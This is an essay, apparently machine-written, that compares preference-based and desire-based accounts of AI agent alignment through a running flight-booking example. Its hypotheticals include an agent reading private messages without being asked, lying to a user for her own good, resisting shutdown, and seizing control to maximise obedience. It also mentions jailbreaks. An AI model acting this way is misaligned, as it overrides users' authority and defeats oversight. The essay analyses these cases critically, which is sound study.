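# Should AI agents do what users ask or satisfy what users desire? Preference-based and desire-based accounts of alignment

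## What an AI agent could follow: instructions, intentions, preferences and desires

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people want them to, but researchers have interpreted that goal differently since the early days of the field. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Gabriel (2020) compares three well-known formulations. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in 1960 that we had better put into a machine "the purpose which we really desire". The Asilomar AI Principles call for systems aligned with human values. Jan Leike and colleagues asked in 2018 how to build agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. Gabriel argues that these formulations differ considerably, although they sound alike.

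The differences matter most for an autonomous agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out many steps towards a goal on a user's behalf without anyone approving each step. Such an agent can be aligned with its user in two senses. It can conform to what she intends and prefers it to do, or it can promote what she desires, including things that have nothing to do with the agent.

### One request, four ways to follow it

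Suppose Dana tells her agent, "Book me the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday." She intends to reach a meeting there at 2 pm that day. She prefers that the agent not spend over €300 or read her private messages without asking. She also desires to make up with her brother, who lives in Lisbon. The agent has only the sentence she typed. Two seats are left on Friday, one for €74 on a flight that lands at 9 pm and one for €320 on a flight that lands at 12:30 pm.

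An agent that followed only Dana's instruction would buy the €74 seat, and she would miss her meeting. An agent that followed her intention would buy the €320 seat. If it also followed her preferences about how it behaves, it would ask her before paying, because the only flight that gets her to the meeting costs more than she wants it to spend without her approval.

An agent that tried to satisfy her desires would have to do much more. It might read her messages to find out how the quarrel with her brother began, book her return for Sunday instead of Friday night, and write to him suggesting dinner. Any of these steps might help bring about something Dana really wants, but she asked for none of them and would object to at least one.

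### What the four terms mean

An **instruction** is what the user tells the agent to do, taken as worded. It is an utterance, not a state of mind, so the agent can read it. The agent has to infer everything else on the list unless the user tells it.

An **intention** is what the user has settled on bringing about by giving the instruction. The idea of settling comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) against treating intentions as mere combinations of desires and beliefs. He pointed out that people make plans, which let them coordinate what they do today with what they will do tomorrow and with what other people are doing. A plan is useful for this only if the person could carry out all of it, so her intentions ought to be consistent with one another and with her beliefs, while her desires need not be. For example, Bratman could rationally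 want to play basketball and finish his paper on the same day, knowing that he could not do both, but it would have been irrational to intend both.

In the book that followed, Bratman (1987) treated intentions as elements of partial plans, which people fill in as they go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) adds that, on his account, intentions control conduct, and people tend to keep them without reconsidering them and use them in reasoning about means. Someone who intends an end and believes that a certain step is necessary for it is under rational pressure to intend the step or give up the end. So an agent that knows Dana intends to be at the meeting can work out that she needs a flight landing before two. It can't draw a similar inference from her wish to make up with her brother, because she may have had that wish for years without deciding to do anything about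 it.

Writers on alignment often use "intention" more loosely. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) says the word can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the user would have endorsed. Only the broader goal is close to Bratman's sense. People expect many consequences that they do not intend. In a case that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe, a man paid to pump water into a house keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisoned. He intends to pump the water, not to poison anyone. Dana has also not settled on an outcome that never occurred to her, even if she would have endorsed it. This loose usage lets people reconstruct "what the user intended" from how things turned out. The paper says evaluators should fix the target beforehand, which seems right for any of the attitudes discussed here.

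A **preference** is a ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations of the form "A prefers X to Y", and contrasts them with notions such as "is desired", which evaluate one item at a time. Everyday usage is messier. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, found four concepts under the one word:

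- enjoying one thing more than another;
- judging one thing better than another, in some respect or overall;
- favouring, as when a hiring rule gives one group a better chance;
- choosing one thing over another when both are on offer.

Hausman thinks preferences in economics are, and should be, mostly overall judgments of the second kind. *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) rejects this and argues that economists don't need to define preferences explicitly.

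An agent's designer needs Hausman's distinction between partial and total rankings, whoever is right about economics. Dana ranks the €74 seat higher on price alone and the €320 seat higher on arrival time alone, and neither partial ranking settles which to buy. A total ranking would, because it covers everything she considers relevant, but she has to work it out, and she may well not have done so when she typed her request.

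A person can rank outcomes or things the agent does. A ranking of things the agent does is a **preference about conduct**. Dana's spending limit is an example, because she would rather the agent ask first than pay €320 without asking.

A **desire** is wanting something to be the case, even if the person isn't comparing it with anything else and it doesn't involve the AI agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), most theories take desires to be for states of affairs. Wanting tea, for example, is wanting it to be the case that one drinks some tea, probably soon. Philosophers disagree about what it is to desire something. On the most widely held theory, it is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. On a rival theory, it is to be disposed to be pleased by its appearing to be the case and displeased by its appearing not to be.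 Other theories appeal to judging the thing good, having one's attention drawn to reasons for it, a form of learning, or some mixture of these.

The choice of theory affects what an agent should count as evidence. Suppose Dana has not phoned her brother in two years. On the pleasure theory, she could clearly still want the reconciliation, since she would be delighted to hear from him. To agree, a defender of the action theory would have to say that she is disposed to act but that something stronger, perhaps embarrassment, holds her back. On either theory, the desire can be a standing one that plays no part in her thinking when she books a flight.

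Philosophers largely agree that someone who intends to do something also wants to do it, at least in the thin sense of being motivated. But a person can clearly want to do something without intending to do it.

### Three differences that run together

People who contrast "doing what the user prefers" with "satisfying what the user desires" tend to change three things at once. They change the kind of attitude, from a ranking or a commitment to a plain want. They change its object, from what the agent does to how the world is. And they often move from something the user has stated to something she has kept to herself. Dana's case shows the usual pattern:

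| What Dana has in mind | Kind | Object | Stated? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Book the cheapest Friday flight | Instruction | The agent's conduct | Yes |
| Reach the 2 pm meeting | Intention | Her own action, which the booking serves | No |
| No spending over €300 and no reading messages without asking | Preference | The agent's conduct | No |
| Make up with her brother | Desire | The state of the world | No |

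But the columns can vary independently. Dana can desire that the agent leave her messages alone, which is a desire about conduct. She can prefer a reconciliation to a promotion, which is a preference about the world. She can also say "I'd love to patch things up with my brother while I'm there", which states the desire without giving an instruction.

I̶n most cases the object matters most.

If we restate the ban on reading messages as a desire, the agent has the same reason not to read them. We can even translate one kind of attitude into another to some extent. Decision theorists can derive the strength of a minimally rational person's preferences from a large enough set of her pairwise preferences. The translation is imperfect because people do not rank everything. Someone may be unable to say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant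 panda, although she wants neither. Stating an attitude gives the agent better evidence of it but does not change what the attitude is about.

### The two accounts

On the **preference-based account**, an agent is aligned with its user to the extent that it conforms to her intentions and to her preferences about its conduct. Paul Christiano gives an account of this kind when he defines an aligned AI as one that tries to do what its operator wants it to do. On the **desire-based account**, an agent is aligned with a person to the extent that it helps satisfy her desires in general.

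The two accounts differ in how an agent should treat preferences or desires, as well as in which of them it should follow. An agent conforms to Dana's preference about her messages simply by not reading them unasked. On the desire-based account, her desire for privacy is weighed against her other desires. If she wanted a reconciliation badly enough, and reading the messages made it likely enough, the better-aligned agent would read them.

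The accounts recommend the same behaviour if Dana prefers that the agent do whatever best satisfies her desires. Some users may want such an agent, but many will want one only for some parts of their lives. In the other parts, the accounts can recommend different behaviour.

The distinction between conduct and the world is also less clear than the definitions suggest, because desires often include conditions on how the desired thing happens. In the encyclopedia entry on desire, Nora wants a cup of tea but might protest that she has not got what she wanted if a robber brings it. Similarly, Dana probably wants her brother to forgive her after hearing from her personally. An apology ghostwritten by her agent could lead to a friendly dinner and still leave that desire unsatisfied. A careful desire-based agent would therefore avoid some of the intrusions that a crude one would commit, but only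 where Dana's desires happen to include the right conditions.

### How the literature uses the words

Other authors may define these terms differently. Much of the alignment literature uses "preference" to mean a ranking of outcomes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a prominent approach that defines human values as preferences, borrows from rational choice theory, and often appears under the names "reward" or "utility". If the outcomes ranked are states of the world at large, such a theory is desire-based in the sense used here, whatever it is called. Arbital's *Linguistic conventions in value alignment*, a glossary page for alignment researchers, likewise ties human preference to the criterion people would use to rate outcomes if they could look at them.

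Other authors use "preference" to describe how a model should behave. In a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, IEAI (2026) describes an ideal model as one that behaves in ways people prefer, and treats explainability as a preference that models explain their decision-making to users. The meaning of "desire" also varies. The forum post *static vs dynamic alignment* uses it for goals, wants and preferences alike. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticizes researchers for rarely dealing explicitly with the difference between values and preferences, and notes that desires and intentions also appear as possible goals.

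*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) separates what people are trying to align from the properties they want it to have, and suggests that many disagreements are about what to align. Work on reducing a language model's fabrications, for instance, concerns the model's skill at a task and requires no view about Dana's brother. In practice, I would ignore the label and check what is being ranked or wanted.

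### Gabriel's six targets

Gabriel's list remains a convenient map of what an agent might follow. His definitions concern one person and one agent, so they fit Dana directly:

| Target | The agent does… | What this could mean for Dana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | "what I instruct it to do" | It buys the €74 seat |
| Expressed intentions | "what I intend it to do" | It finds a flight that reaches the meeting |
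| Revealed preferences | "what my behaviour reveals I prefer" | It copies the trade-offs between price and time in her past bookings |
| Informed preferences or desires | "what I would want it to do if I were rational and informed" | It books nothing, if the meeting has moved online and she has not heard |
| Interest or well-being | what is best for me, objectively speaking | It urges her to stay at home, if she is ill |
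| Values | "what it morally ought to do, as defined by the individual or society" | It leaves her brother alone, if he has asked for that |

Gabriel finds a fault in each target on the list. An agent that follows instructions literally can produce results the user never wanted, as King Midas's wish did. Intentions can rest on mistakes or aim at harm. Preferences inferred from behaviour reflect addiction and ignorance, and people who have had little learn to want little. Even a rational and fully informed person may want to hurt someone. A person's interests do not settle what she is entitled to at other people's expense. Gabriel favours principles that combine several of these targets and let the user direct the agent within limits.

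Gabriel calls the fourth entry "informed preferences or desires", but he defines it by what an idealised user would want *the agent to do*. It concerns the agent's conduct, so it is a preference-based target on the definitions above. No entry is specifically for desires about the world in general. The closest is revealed preferences, where Gabriel describes an agent that works out what people are optimising for and then helps them achieve it.

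The wording matters even if Dana is rational and informed, because she might still not want her agent to do whatever satisfies her informed desires. She could know everything relevant, want the reconciliation very much, and still want her software to stay out of her family, without being irrational. Idealising the user therefore does not make the two accounts agree, and a theory of which desires count will not do so on its own either.

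### Why autonomy widens the gap

A search engine that lists Friday's flights leaves nearly every choice to Dana, who sees the arrival times and picks a flight. An agent that books the flight has to choose the fare class, the bag, the seat, the payment card and the return, and her request covers almost none of this. Gabriel makes the related point that people may be unable to give continuous direction to a system that works much faster than they do, so it needs to make sound decisions by default. He connects this with Bratman's partial plans. A person fills in the gaps in her plan when she reaches them, drawing on everything else she cares about, but a fast agent reaches those gaps before she does.

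Agents that run all the time must also decide whether to act at all. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls this the activation problem. His example is a personal agent that receives, within a short interval, a critical warning from a system at its user's work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and a health alert because the user has not moved for hours. The agent has no current instruction about any of them. It must decide whether to interrupt, ask, wait or keep quiet, and the right order for handling them would change if the family messages were about a child on the way to hospital. Ferreira, who works at Wyrde AI, offers a theory without experiments, so his paper doesn't show how often real agents get this wrong. It does show that agents face a growing class of decisions they can't settle by following an instruction.

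The two accounts fill such gaps differently. Suppose Dana approves the €320 flight and the airline cancels it at three in the morning, with one seat left on another flight at €410. On the preference-based account, the agent should wake her, because she wants it to ask before spending that much. If she doesn't answer and has no preference about what it should do then, the account gives no further guidance and the designer has to supply a default. The desire-based account rarely leaves the agent without guidance, since one option will nearly always serve more of her desires than the others. It would also give the agent a reason to consider writing to her brother.

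## Choosing the target: what the user wants the system to do, or what the user wants

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published a definition of alignment that other writers have often adopted. He called an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition concerns what the system is trying to do, rather than how well it succeeds. It also limits the target to what H wants *the system* to do, which leaves out most of what H wants. The main choice in setting a target for an autonomous agent is whether to keep that limit.

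### Trying to do what someone wants

Christiano had in mind a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what an employer wants. The assistant might misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect or not know some of the employer's preferences, and still be aligned in Christiano's sense. Learning more about the employer would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned.

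Christiano illustrated this with a system that goes out to buy apples because it believes H likes them, when H really prefers oranges. Philosophers distinguish two readings of the claim that the system is trying to do what H wants. On the *de dicto* reading, the system aims to do whatever H wants, and it is pursuing that aim with a mistaken belief about fruit. On the *de re* reading, "what H wants" refers to the purchase of oranges, so the system is aligned only if it is trying to buy oranges. Christiano chose the *de dicto* reading, so he counts the apple-buyer as aligned.

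The choice of reading affects how to test an agent. Suppose Dana's agent buys the €74 seat because it wrongly thinks that price is all she cares about. It is aligned *de dicto* and misaligned *de re*. Dana can check the *de re* claim by looking at the arrival time, but the *de dicto* claim is harder to check because an agent secretly maximising the airline's profits might have bought the same seat. She would learn more by telling the agent about the meeting and seeing whether it tries to fix the booking.

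Many engineers use "aligned" to mean that a system succeeds, rather than that it tries. Jha and colleagues call this usage Task Reliability. Under this definition, an AI is aligned if it does what we want, and misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones. The apple-buyer is therefore misaligned. Critics of Christiano similarly complained that his definition moves important problems from "alignment" to "competence". Their examples included helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AI systems. Christiano replied that he wanted to separate the problems so that people could compare them, and he withdrew the suggestion that the ones he had left out were less urgent.

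Either account allows both readings. An agent can try to satisfy Dana's desires, whatever they are, while being wrong about what they are. But the accounts differ over an unstated step in the apple example. H never asked for apples. The system goes from "H likes apples" to "H wants me to buy apples", and so from a desire about the world to a preference about the system's conduct. On the preference-based account, the agent needs some reason to believe that H wants it to buy apples before it does so, while on the desire-based account it is enough that H likes apples, if buying them is the best way to serve H's desires.

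### The case for following what the user wants the agent to do

The simplest argument for the preference-based account is that a user has authority over what is done in her name. Dana's agent pays with her card, and if it writes to her brother, he will hold her responsible for the message, so she has a claim to decide which of these things it does, even if the result is good without her say. If a friend sells your car without asking, you can reasonably object even if you wanted to get rid of it and the price was excellent.

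Seth Herd, who writes about aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), gives a similar example in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*. A good employee may be quite certain that the boss, deep down, wants a vacation, but still won't arrange cover for the boss's work for the next month without asking. The boss would probably dislike having someone else make that decision, even though it fulfils a deep desire. If the boss asks for a European division, the same employee discusses possible plans before committing the budget, since each plan would open some opportunities and close others.

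What a user has said is also easier to find out than what she desires. Herd estimated that the language models available when he wrote understood what people meant more than 90% of the time, though he cited no measurement. If Dana's instruction is ambiguous, the agent can ask what she meant, and she can usually answer. But she may be unable to say how much she wants to make up with her brother compared with keeping her weekend free.

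This makes it easier to correct the agent and to hold someone responsible for what it did. If the agent exceeds Dana's spending limit, she can point to the limit and the payment. If the agent instead claims the payment served her desires on balance, she has to dispute its estimate of those desires, and it may have more data about them than she can inspect.

Herd's own argument concerns much more powerful systems. By AGI he means a goal-directed system that can reflect on itself and keep learning on its own. He proposes that its central goal should be to follow instructions as its principal (the person it answers to) meant them, and to check with that person before doing anything consequential. He calls this "do what I mean and check". He contrasts it with value alignment, which means building an AGI that holds human values and acts on them independently.

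Herd thinks value alignment is harder than instruction-following because nobody knows how to specify human values precisely enough, and an independent system would leave little room to fix mistakes after launch. Instruction-following can start out imperfect. The developers tell the system to report its goals truthfully and ask how it would interpret various commands. If they dislike the answers, they shut it down and rework it. They repeat these checks as the system gets smarter. This only works if the system already does roughly what they say and its abilities grow slowly. Herd expects months or years between near-human and superhuman systems, but accepts that a fast transition might make the plan unworkable.

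This comparison doesn't quite fit Dana's case, because a desire-based agent that books her travel would serve only her, and she could probably switch it off. But Herd's point about errors still applies. An agent that misunderstands her request can usually discover the mistake by asking her one question, but it could ask many questions about her desires without discovering a mistake, because she is unsure of the answers herself.

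Herd's agent is also narrower than the preference-based account requires. It learns what people tend to mean by what they say, but does not try to learn what they want. Herd would not give it a general motive to be helpful, because it would then have to decide what counts as helpful. The agent would follow Dana's unspoken €300 limit only if the limit was part of what she meant or she had put it in a standing instruction.

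### Problems with following instructions

Herd later wrote a list of problems with his own proposal. One is that a system trained to carry out its latest instruction has a reason to stop people from changing that instruction, since it can't fetch the coffee if someone gives it a different goal. Herd's best fix is to make the *next* instruction matter most. But then the system has a reason to resist being shut down, because it can't follow any instructions afterwards. So he adds a ranked list of standing orders, which he admits feels like a clumsy hack: shut down if told to, then stay open to new instructions, then do the current task.

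Other problems on the list concern the people giving the orders. Developers must decide who counts as a principal, what happens if principals disagree or one of them dies, and how the system will recognise an impostor. Users can jailbreak language models by wording a prompt so that the model ignores its restrictions. Training a model further to follow instructions could make it more willing to obey an intruder. The real principal may also give foolish or malicious orders.

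Herd also expects developers to train systems to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems. A system with a memory could think about how these goals fit together and settle on a balance that nobody intended. He concluded that instruction-following was harder than he first thought, but probably still easier than full value alignment. Some of these problems affect both accounts. A desire-based agent also needs to know whose desires it is serving, and people who give malicious orders usually have malicious desires.

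Another critic goes further and argues that being aligned with someone's intent is not a coherent idea, because people have many conflicting urges and companies are even more conflicted. To follow an instruction such as "Optimize this processor" safely, a system must work out how far to go and what trade-offs to accept. It can ask, but the answers will contain new ambiguities, so it must also decide when to stop asking. It must settle conflicts between instructions and refuse requests whose results the person would hate.

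The critic thinks a system would need a very full model of the person's values to do all this. Intent alignment would then become something like coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should do what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. A system that stopped short of this would eventually do something its developers did not want.

Herd partly agrees. He says people don't have many long-term intentions, so long-term intent alignment is pretty much incoherent. He instead defends following particular instructions as the person intended them, where she has formed an intention.

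Herd's reply seems good for ordinary errands. Dana intends to reach a 2 pm meeting, and intentions, unlike desires, ought to be consistent with one another. Conflicts among a person's desires should therefore cause more problems for an agent that tries to satisfy them than for one that follows the person's intentions. But the reply does not help when the airline cancels her flight at three in the morning and Dana has formed no intention about the €410 seat.

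Better understanding of the user also probably would not turn intent alignment into alignment with deeper values. An agent that understood Dana perfectly would know how much she wants to make up with her brother, but also that she did not mean for it to act on that when she asked for a flight.

### The case for serving what the user wants

Defenders of the desire-based account can start from the reasons people give instructions. Dana asked for a ticket so that she could get to a meeting, and she presumably wants to be there for some further reason, such as keeping a client. If the client has already gone elsewhere, the ticket is useless to her, even if it matches exactly what she said and intended. On this view, following instructions is a good rule of thumb because it usually gets people what they want, and an agent has no reason to follow them when it doesn't.

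Instructions are also always incomplete. When Dana's instruction doesn't settle a choice, her agent has to rely on something else, and her desires are the obvious candidate. A defender of the desire-based account might ask why the agent can use her desires to choose a seat but not to decide whether she should fly at all.

An agent that acts on what people ask for also gives the most help to people who know what to ask for. Someone who has never heard of a tax credit will not tell her agent to claim it. A preference-based agent could still help her, but only if she had thought to ask it to look out for such things.

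Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, proposed in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences. The machine should start out uncertain about what those preferences are and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. Russell uses "preferences" to mean a person's ranking of the ways the future could go, which covers anything the person might care about, so his proposal is desire-based.

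Russell wanted to avoid machines that pursue a fixed, badly specified objective. A machine that is uncertain about what people want has a reason to ask them and to let them switch it off. It treats instructions as evidence, so it normally does what Dana says because her saying it is a good sign that she would prefer the result. This account is elegant because it explains both why an agent should usually follow instructions and why it sometimes shouldn't. It also implies that Dana's instructions matter only for what they reveal about her preferences and what following them achieves.

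### Paternalism and overreach

In Herd's example of the boss, the employee is right about what the boss wants but overreaches by making a decision that belongs to the boss. A desire-based agent can partly allow for this, because the boss also wants to make such decisions. But it will still go ahead if it thinks the boss needs the vacation badly enough.

Paternalism is the more worrying version, since it can involve lying. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), a position paper for a machine learning workshop, Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan describe what they call the paternalism loophole. A system trained to produce good results instead of answers that people approve of could learn to deceive people for their own good, because people often do better with an inflated view of their prospects. A patient who is overconfident in a treatment may stick to it, and a runner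 may keep training if somebody exaggerates her chances. Kazeev and Phan treat this as the mirror image of sycophancy, in which a system tells people what they want to hear to win their approval.

Dana's agent could easily find a lie of this kind, such as telling her that Friday night's return flights are full so that she stays in Lisbon for the weekend and calls her brother. She presumably desires not to be lied to, and the lie frustrates that desire even if she never finds out, because she wants to be told the truth and not merely to believe that she has been. But the agent could still lie if it gave other desires more weight. Kazeev and Phan conclude that honesty has to constrain how a system pursues its objective, rather than being one more thing to weigh. A desire-based account that accepts this constraint is no longer based only on desires.

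An agent can also change a person's desires. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* warns that a system optimising for a person's current preferences may shift or manipulate them in undesirable ways. If the agent led Dana to care less about her brother, she would have one fewer unsatisfied desire. A desire-based theory needs to explain why this would not count as a success, for instance by counting only the desires she had before the agent intervened. But people sometimes change for good reasons, and an agent that kept serving their old desires would then fail them.

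People also leave some options unranked, so there is not always a best option to find. A desire-based agent that gave a single score to each of two careers the person had not ranked would produce a recommendation, but the ranking would come from the scoring method rather than the person.

### Do the two accounts collapse into one?

Dana could make the accounts agree by telling her agent, "Do whatever best satisfies my desires." A preference-based agent would then seem to become a desire-based one. One reader similarly asked about Herd's proposal whether people could simply tell an instruction-following superintelligence to do the right thing, and then leave it alone.

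The instruction would make the agents behave alike for a while, but the preference-based agent would be acting on Dana's permission. If she withdrew it, that agent would have to stop. A desire-based agent would treat the withdrawal as information about her desires, and might decide that she still wants most of the same things. The permission also covers only what Dana meant by it. If she was thinking of travel arrangements, a preference-based agent shouldn't take it as permission to read her messages.

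The argument also runs the other way. If Dana has a strong desire for her agent to obey her, an agent that satisfies her desires will obey. But how strong does the desire have to be? Some invented numbers help here. Suppose we could measure desires on one scale, and Dana's wish that the agent leave her messages alone has a strength of 5. Her wish to make up with her brother has a strength of 20, and reading the messages would raise the chance of a reconciliation from 10% to 40%. The expected gain is

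20 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 6,

which is more than 5, so the desire-based agent reads the messages. If her wish for privacy had a strength of 7, it would leave them alone, just as a preference-based agent would. But if reading them raised the chance to 50%, the gain would be 8 and the agent would read them after all. The preference-based agent doesn't do this sum. It leaves the messages alone until Dana says otherwise.

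The two agents would behave alike in every such case if Dana's desire to be obeyed outweighed everything else, but few people have a desire like that. Even then, an agent that *promotes* obedience could disobey once in order to obey more often later, for example by ignoring an order to shut down. Herd recognises the same danger in his own proposal. He says that an AGI that tried to maximise how well it followed instructions might take over the world to make sure it could carry out all its future commands. So the remaining difference is between conforming to what someone wants the agent to do and treating the satisfaction of that desire as something to maximise.

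### A third answer: standards for the agent's role

Some philosophers and computer scientists reject both targets. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue against what they call the preferentist approach, which they divide into four theses:

1. Human behaviour is well modelled as roughly maximising the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility function can represent.
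2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. To be aligned with one person, a system should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
4. To be aligned with many people, it should maximise the satisfaction of their combined preferences.

Against the first thesis, they point out that people systematically depart from optimal choice, leave some options unranked, and construct preferences from their values and reasons. They also argue that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility, and that expected utility theory provides no standard for which preferences are acceptable. These arguments undermine the second thesis and weaken the case for the third.

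The third thesis, as worded, is close to the desire-based account. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also use "preference matching" for methods that make a system's behaviour conform to a user's preferences, so they are partly criticising the preference-based account too. Their main objection is that preferences are too unstable to be the target for an assistant that helps someone with everything over many years. Some preferences change because the person learns something, and an agent could handle those changes by asking what she would prefer with more information. In other cases her values drift, or she chooses a new way of life. Neither her old nor her new preferences are then better informed, and the agent can't determine from her preferences alone which to follow.

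They don't object to preference matching for narrow tasks, and travel planning is one of their examples. People buying a ticket usually know how to trade time against comfort. It is therefore reasonable to use Dana's preferences to choose her seat, but not to settle her relationship with her brother.

For a general-purpose assistant, the paper proposes the ideal of a good assistant as the target. A good assistant does not assume that it knows what a user prefers, or that her preferences in one setting apply in another. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision and doesn't try to optimise her life. It respects the values behind her requests and lets them change without manipulating them. It also respects other people. It still has to learn what Dana likes, but that is separate from learning how to assist her. The paper argues that developers already use a similar target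 when they ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless and truthful, because the raters apply a standard rather than report what they personally want.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the standard, with different standards for different systems, as self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road. Iason Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling reach a similar view by a different argument in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). They argue that two common targets, human intentions and "helpful, honest and harmless", are incomplete because they give too little guidance to systems that work in many settings and affect several parties. They also think the usual justification for these targets is of the wrong kind, since it neglects the need to justify AI systems' actions to the people they affect. They propose that systems should follow principles that come out of fair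 processes.

According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), such principles would settle how far the claims of users, developers and the rest of society extend when those claims conflict. The principles would come from fair public deliberation, and people would actively endorse them. They might vary with local customs and with the kind of work the assistant does.

A fair process might still produce bad principles. Kazeev and Phan object that if the parties to a negotiation hold harmful values, the procedure may endorse them. They cite a UNICEF estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that agreeing on a procedure also leaves other sources of misalignment in place. For example, a system could fail to learn the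 agreed principles.

Kazeev and Phan instead propose competence as the objective, with factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as constraints on how a system may pursue it. These constraints form a fixed floor that applies regardless of what people prefer. Within them, a system can adapt to local customs and reasonable disagreements, such as how much weight to give family obligations. Kazeev and Phan think this floor reflects what people want from AI on reflection, even though people often reward flattery in the moment.

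Kazeev and Phan accept that the minimum standards they chose belong to a particular tradition. They argue that each standard can be judged by something other than its popularity: accuracy by the facts, competence by results, honesty by what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably to everyone. This is convincing for accuracy, but less so for competence, because someone has to choose which results count. They say the user's goal determines this, so their position is closer to the other two than it first appears. For a single user with an ordinary errand, it amounts to serving her goal without lying or breaking the law.

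Defenders of the preference-based account could say something similar about the good assistant. Most users already want an agent to ask before acting on a guess, stay out of people's lives and be honest. The role standard would then be a useful summary of common preferences about conduct, and a good default for users who haven't stated their own. It would conflict only with the preferences of unusual users. Suppose Dana wants a pushy assistant that runs her life, and this affects nobody else. If the standard forbids this, it seems to take away authority that she ought to have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow a good deal of personalisation, so they might agree that Dana should be able to have this assistant, but then her preferences would decide the matter.

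A defender of the desire-based account can reply that standards need a justification too, and that it will probably refer to what people want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* allows for this when it suggests giving copyright holders a veto over AI systems that copy their work, which it says could be seen as a policy everyone would prefer on reflection. The defender could add that informed preferences deal with mistakes, and that people's desires include concern for others. The paper grants that both points help, but calls them partial solutions because neither determines which preferences deserve to count.

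### When a user's wishes harm other people

Suppose Dana asks her agent to guess her brother's email password so that she can see what he has been saying about her. Under Christiano's definition, an agent that tries to do this is aligned with Dana. Under the preference-based account, her brother's objection matters only if Dana cares about it.

Defenders of this account of alignment can accept this and add limits from outside it. A lawyer's loyalty to a client does not extend to forging evidence, and we don't have to redefine loyalty to explain why. Having one word for an agent's relation to its user and another for whether its behaviour is acceptable overall would be useful. But a developer who adds limits this way still has to choose them, and the account will not help with that. Herd thinks the most likely outcome is that developers solve the technical problem but society fails to handle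 the results, with people using obedient and very powerful systems against each other.

The desire-based account has the same gap if the agent serves only Dana, and it adds a danger, because an agent that acts on unspoken desires might break into her brother's account without being asked. It might also refuse when she does ask, because he could find out and never speak to her again. His privacy would then depend on how likely the agent thought he was to find out. If Dana cares about him for his own sake, his interests count for more, but only as much as she cares.

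A desire-based agent could instead count everyone's desires. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that people often cite in support of this. Suppose that each person and the AI system all maximise expected utility, that they share the same beliefs, and that the system prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. Then the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of everyone's:

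U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal. Her brother would then count as much as Dana.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that we can compare the strength of different people's preferences as the sum requires, and they think no developer answerable to investors and a government would build such a system. A sum also lets many small benefits outweigh a serious wrong to one person. If most people would enjoy stories copied from an author who objects, the sum may favor copying them. Dana might also reasonably wonder in what sense the agent is still hers, since any stranger's desires would carry as much weight as her own.

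The third answer handles her request most directly. A good assistant would refuse to break into the account and might try to talk her out of the idea. Under Gabriel and Keeling's approach, the principles must also treat her brother's own claim fairly. For Kazeev and Phan, lawfulness should rule out the break-in in most countries, but it would not stop Dana from sending him a cruel but legal message. They leave such cases to separate safety rules. Jha and colleagues describe a wider concept, Social Judiciousness, under which a system is misaligned if it creates or worsens undesirable social trends. That could cover harms too diffuse for any one person to complain about, but somebody has to decide which trends are undesirable.

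### How the three answers apply

The table assumes that no outside rules restrict the first two kinds of agent.

| Case | Follow what the user wants the agent to do | Satisfy what the user desires | Follow a standard for the role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The only seat that gets Dana to her meeting costs €320, and she is free to answer | Ask her before paying | Ask her, because it costs little and she wants to be asked | Ask her before paying |
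| Dana's messages would show how to mend the quarrel with her brother, but she has not asked for help | Leave them alone | Read them if the likely benefit outweighs her wish for privacy | Leave them alone, and help if she raises the subject |
| Dana asks the agent to break into her brother's email | Do it | Do it, unless the risk to the reconciliation or another of her desires outweighs the benefit | Refuse |
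| A runner asks whether she is on course for her target time, and an exaggerated answer would keep her training | Tell her the truth, unless she has said she would rather have encouragement | Exaggerate if finishing the race matters more to her than an honest answer | Tell her the truth, and choose a kind way to put it |

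## Deciding which desires count

An agent that serves Dana's desires must first decide which of them to serve, because not all of them seem to give it something to do. Besides wanting to make up with her brother, she wants a cigarette. She wants a woman she once met on a train to recover from an illness, and she wants her cousin to lose an election. She also wants to go to a concert, not knowing that the band has cancelled it.

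Most rules for selecting desires come from philosophers asking what makes a person's life go well. Many of these philosophers defend the desire-satisfaction theory of welfare, which says that something is good for a person to the extent that she desires it. A rule that correctly identifies which desires matter for Dana's welfare could still be the wrong rule for her agent to follow, because she wants help with many things that don't improve her welfare.

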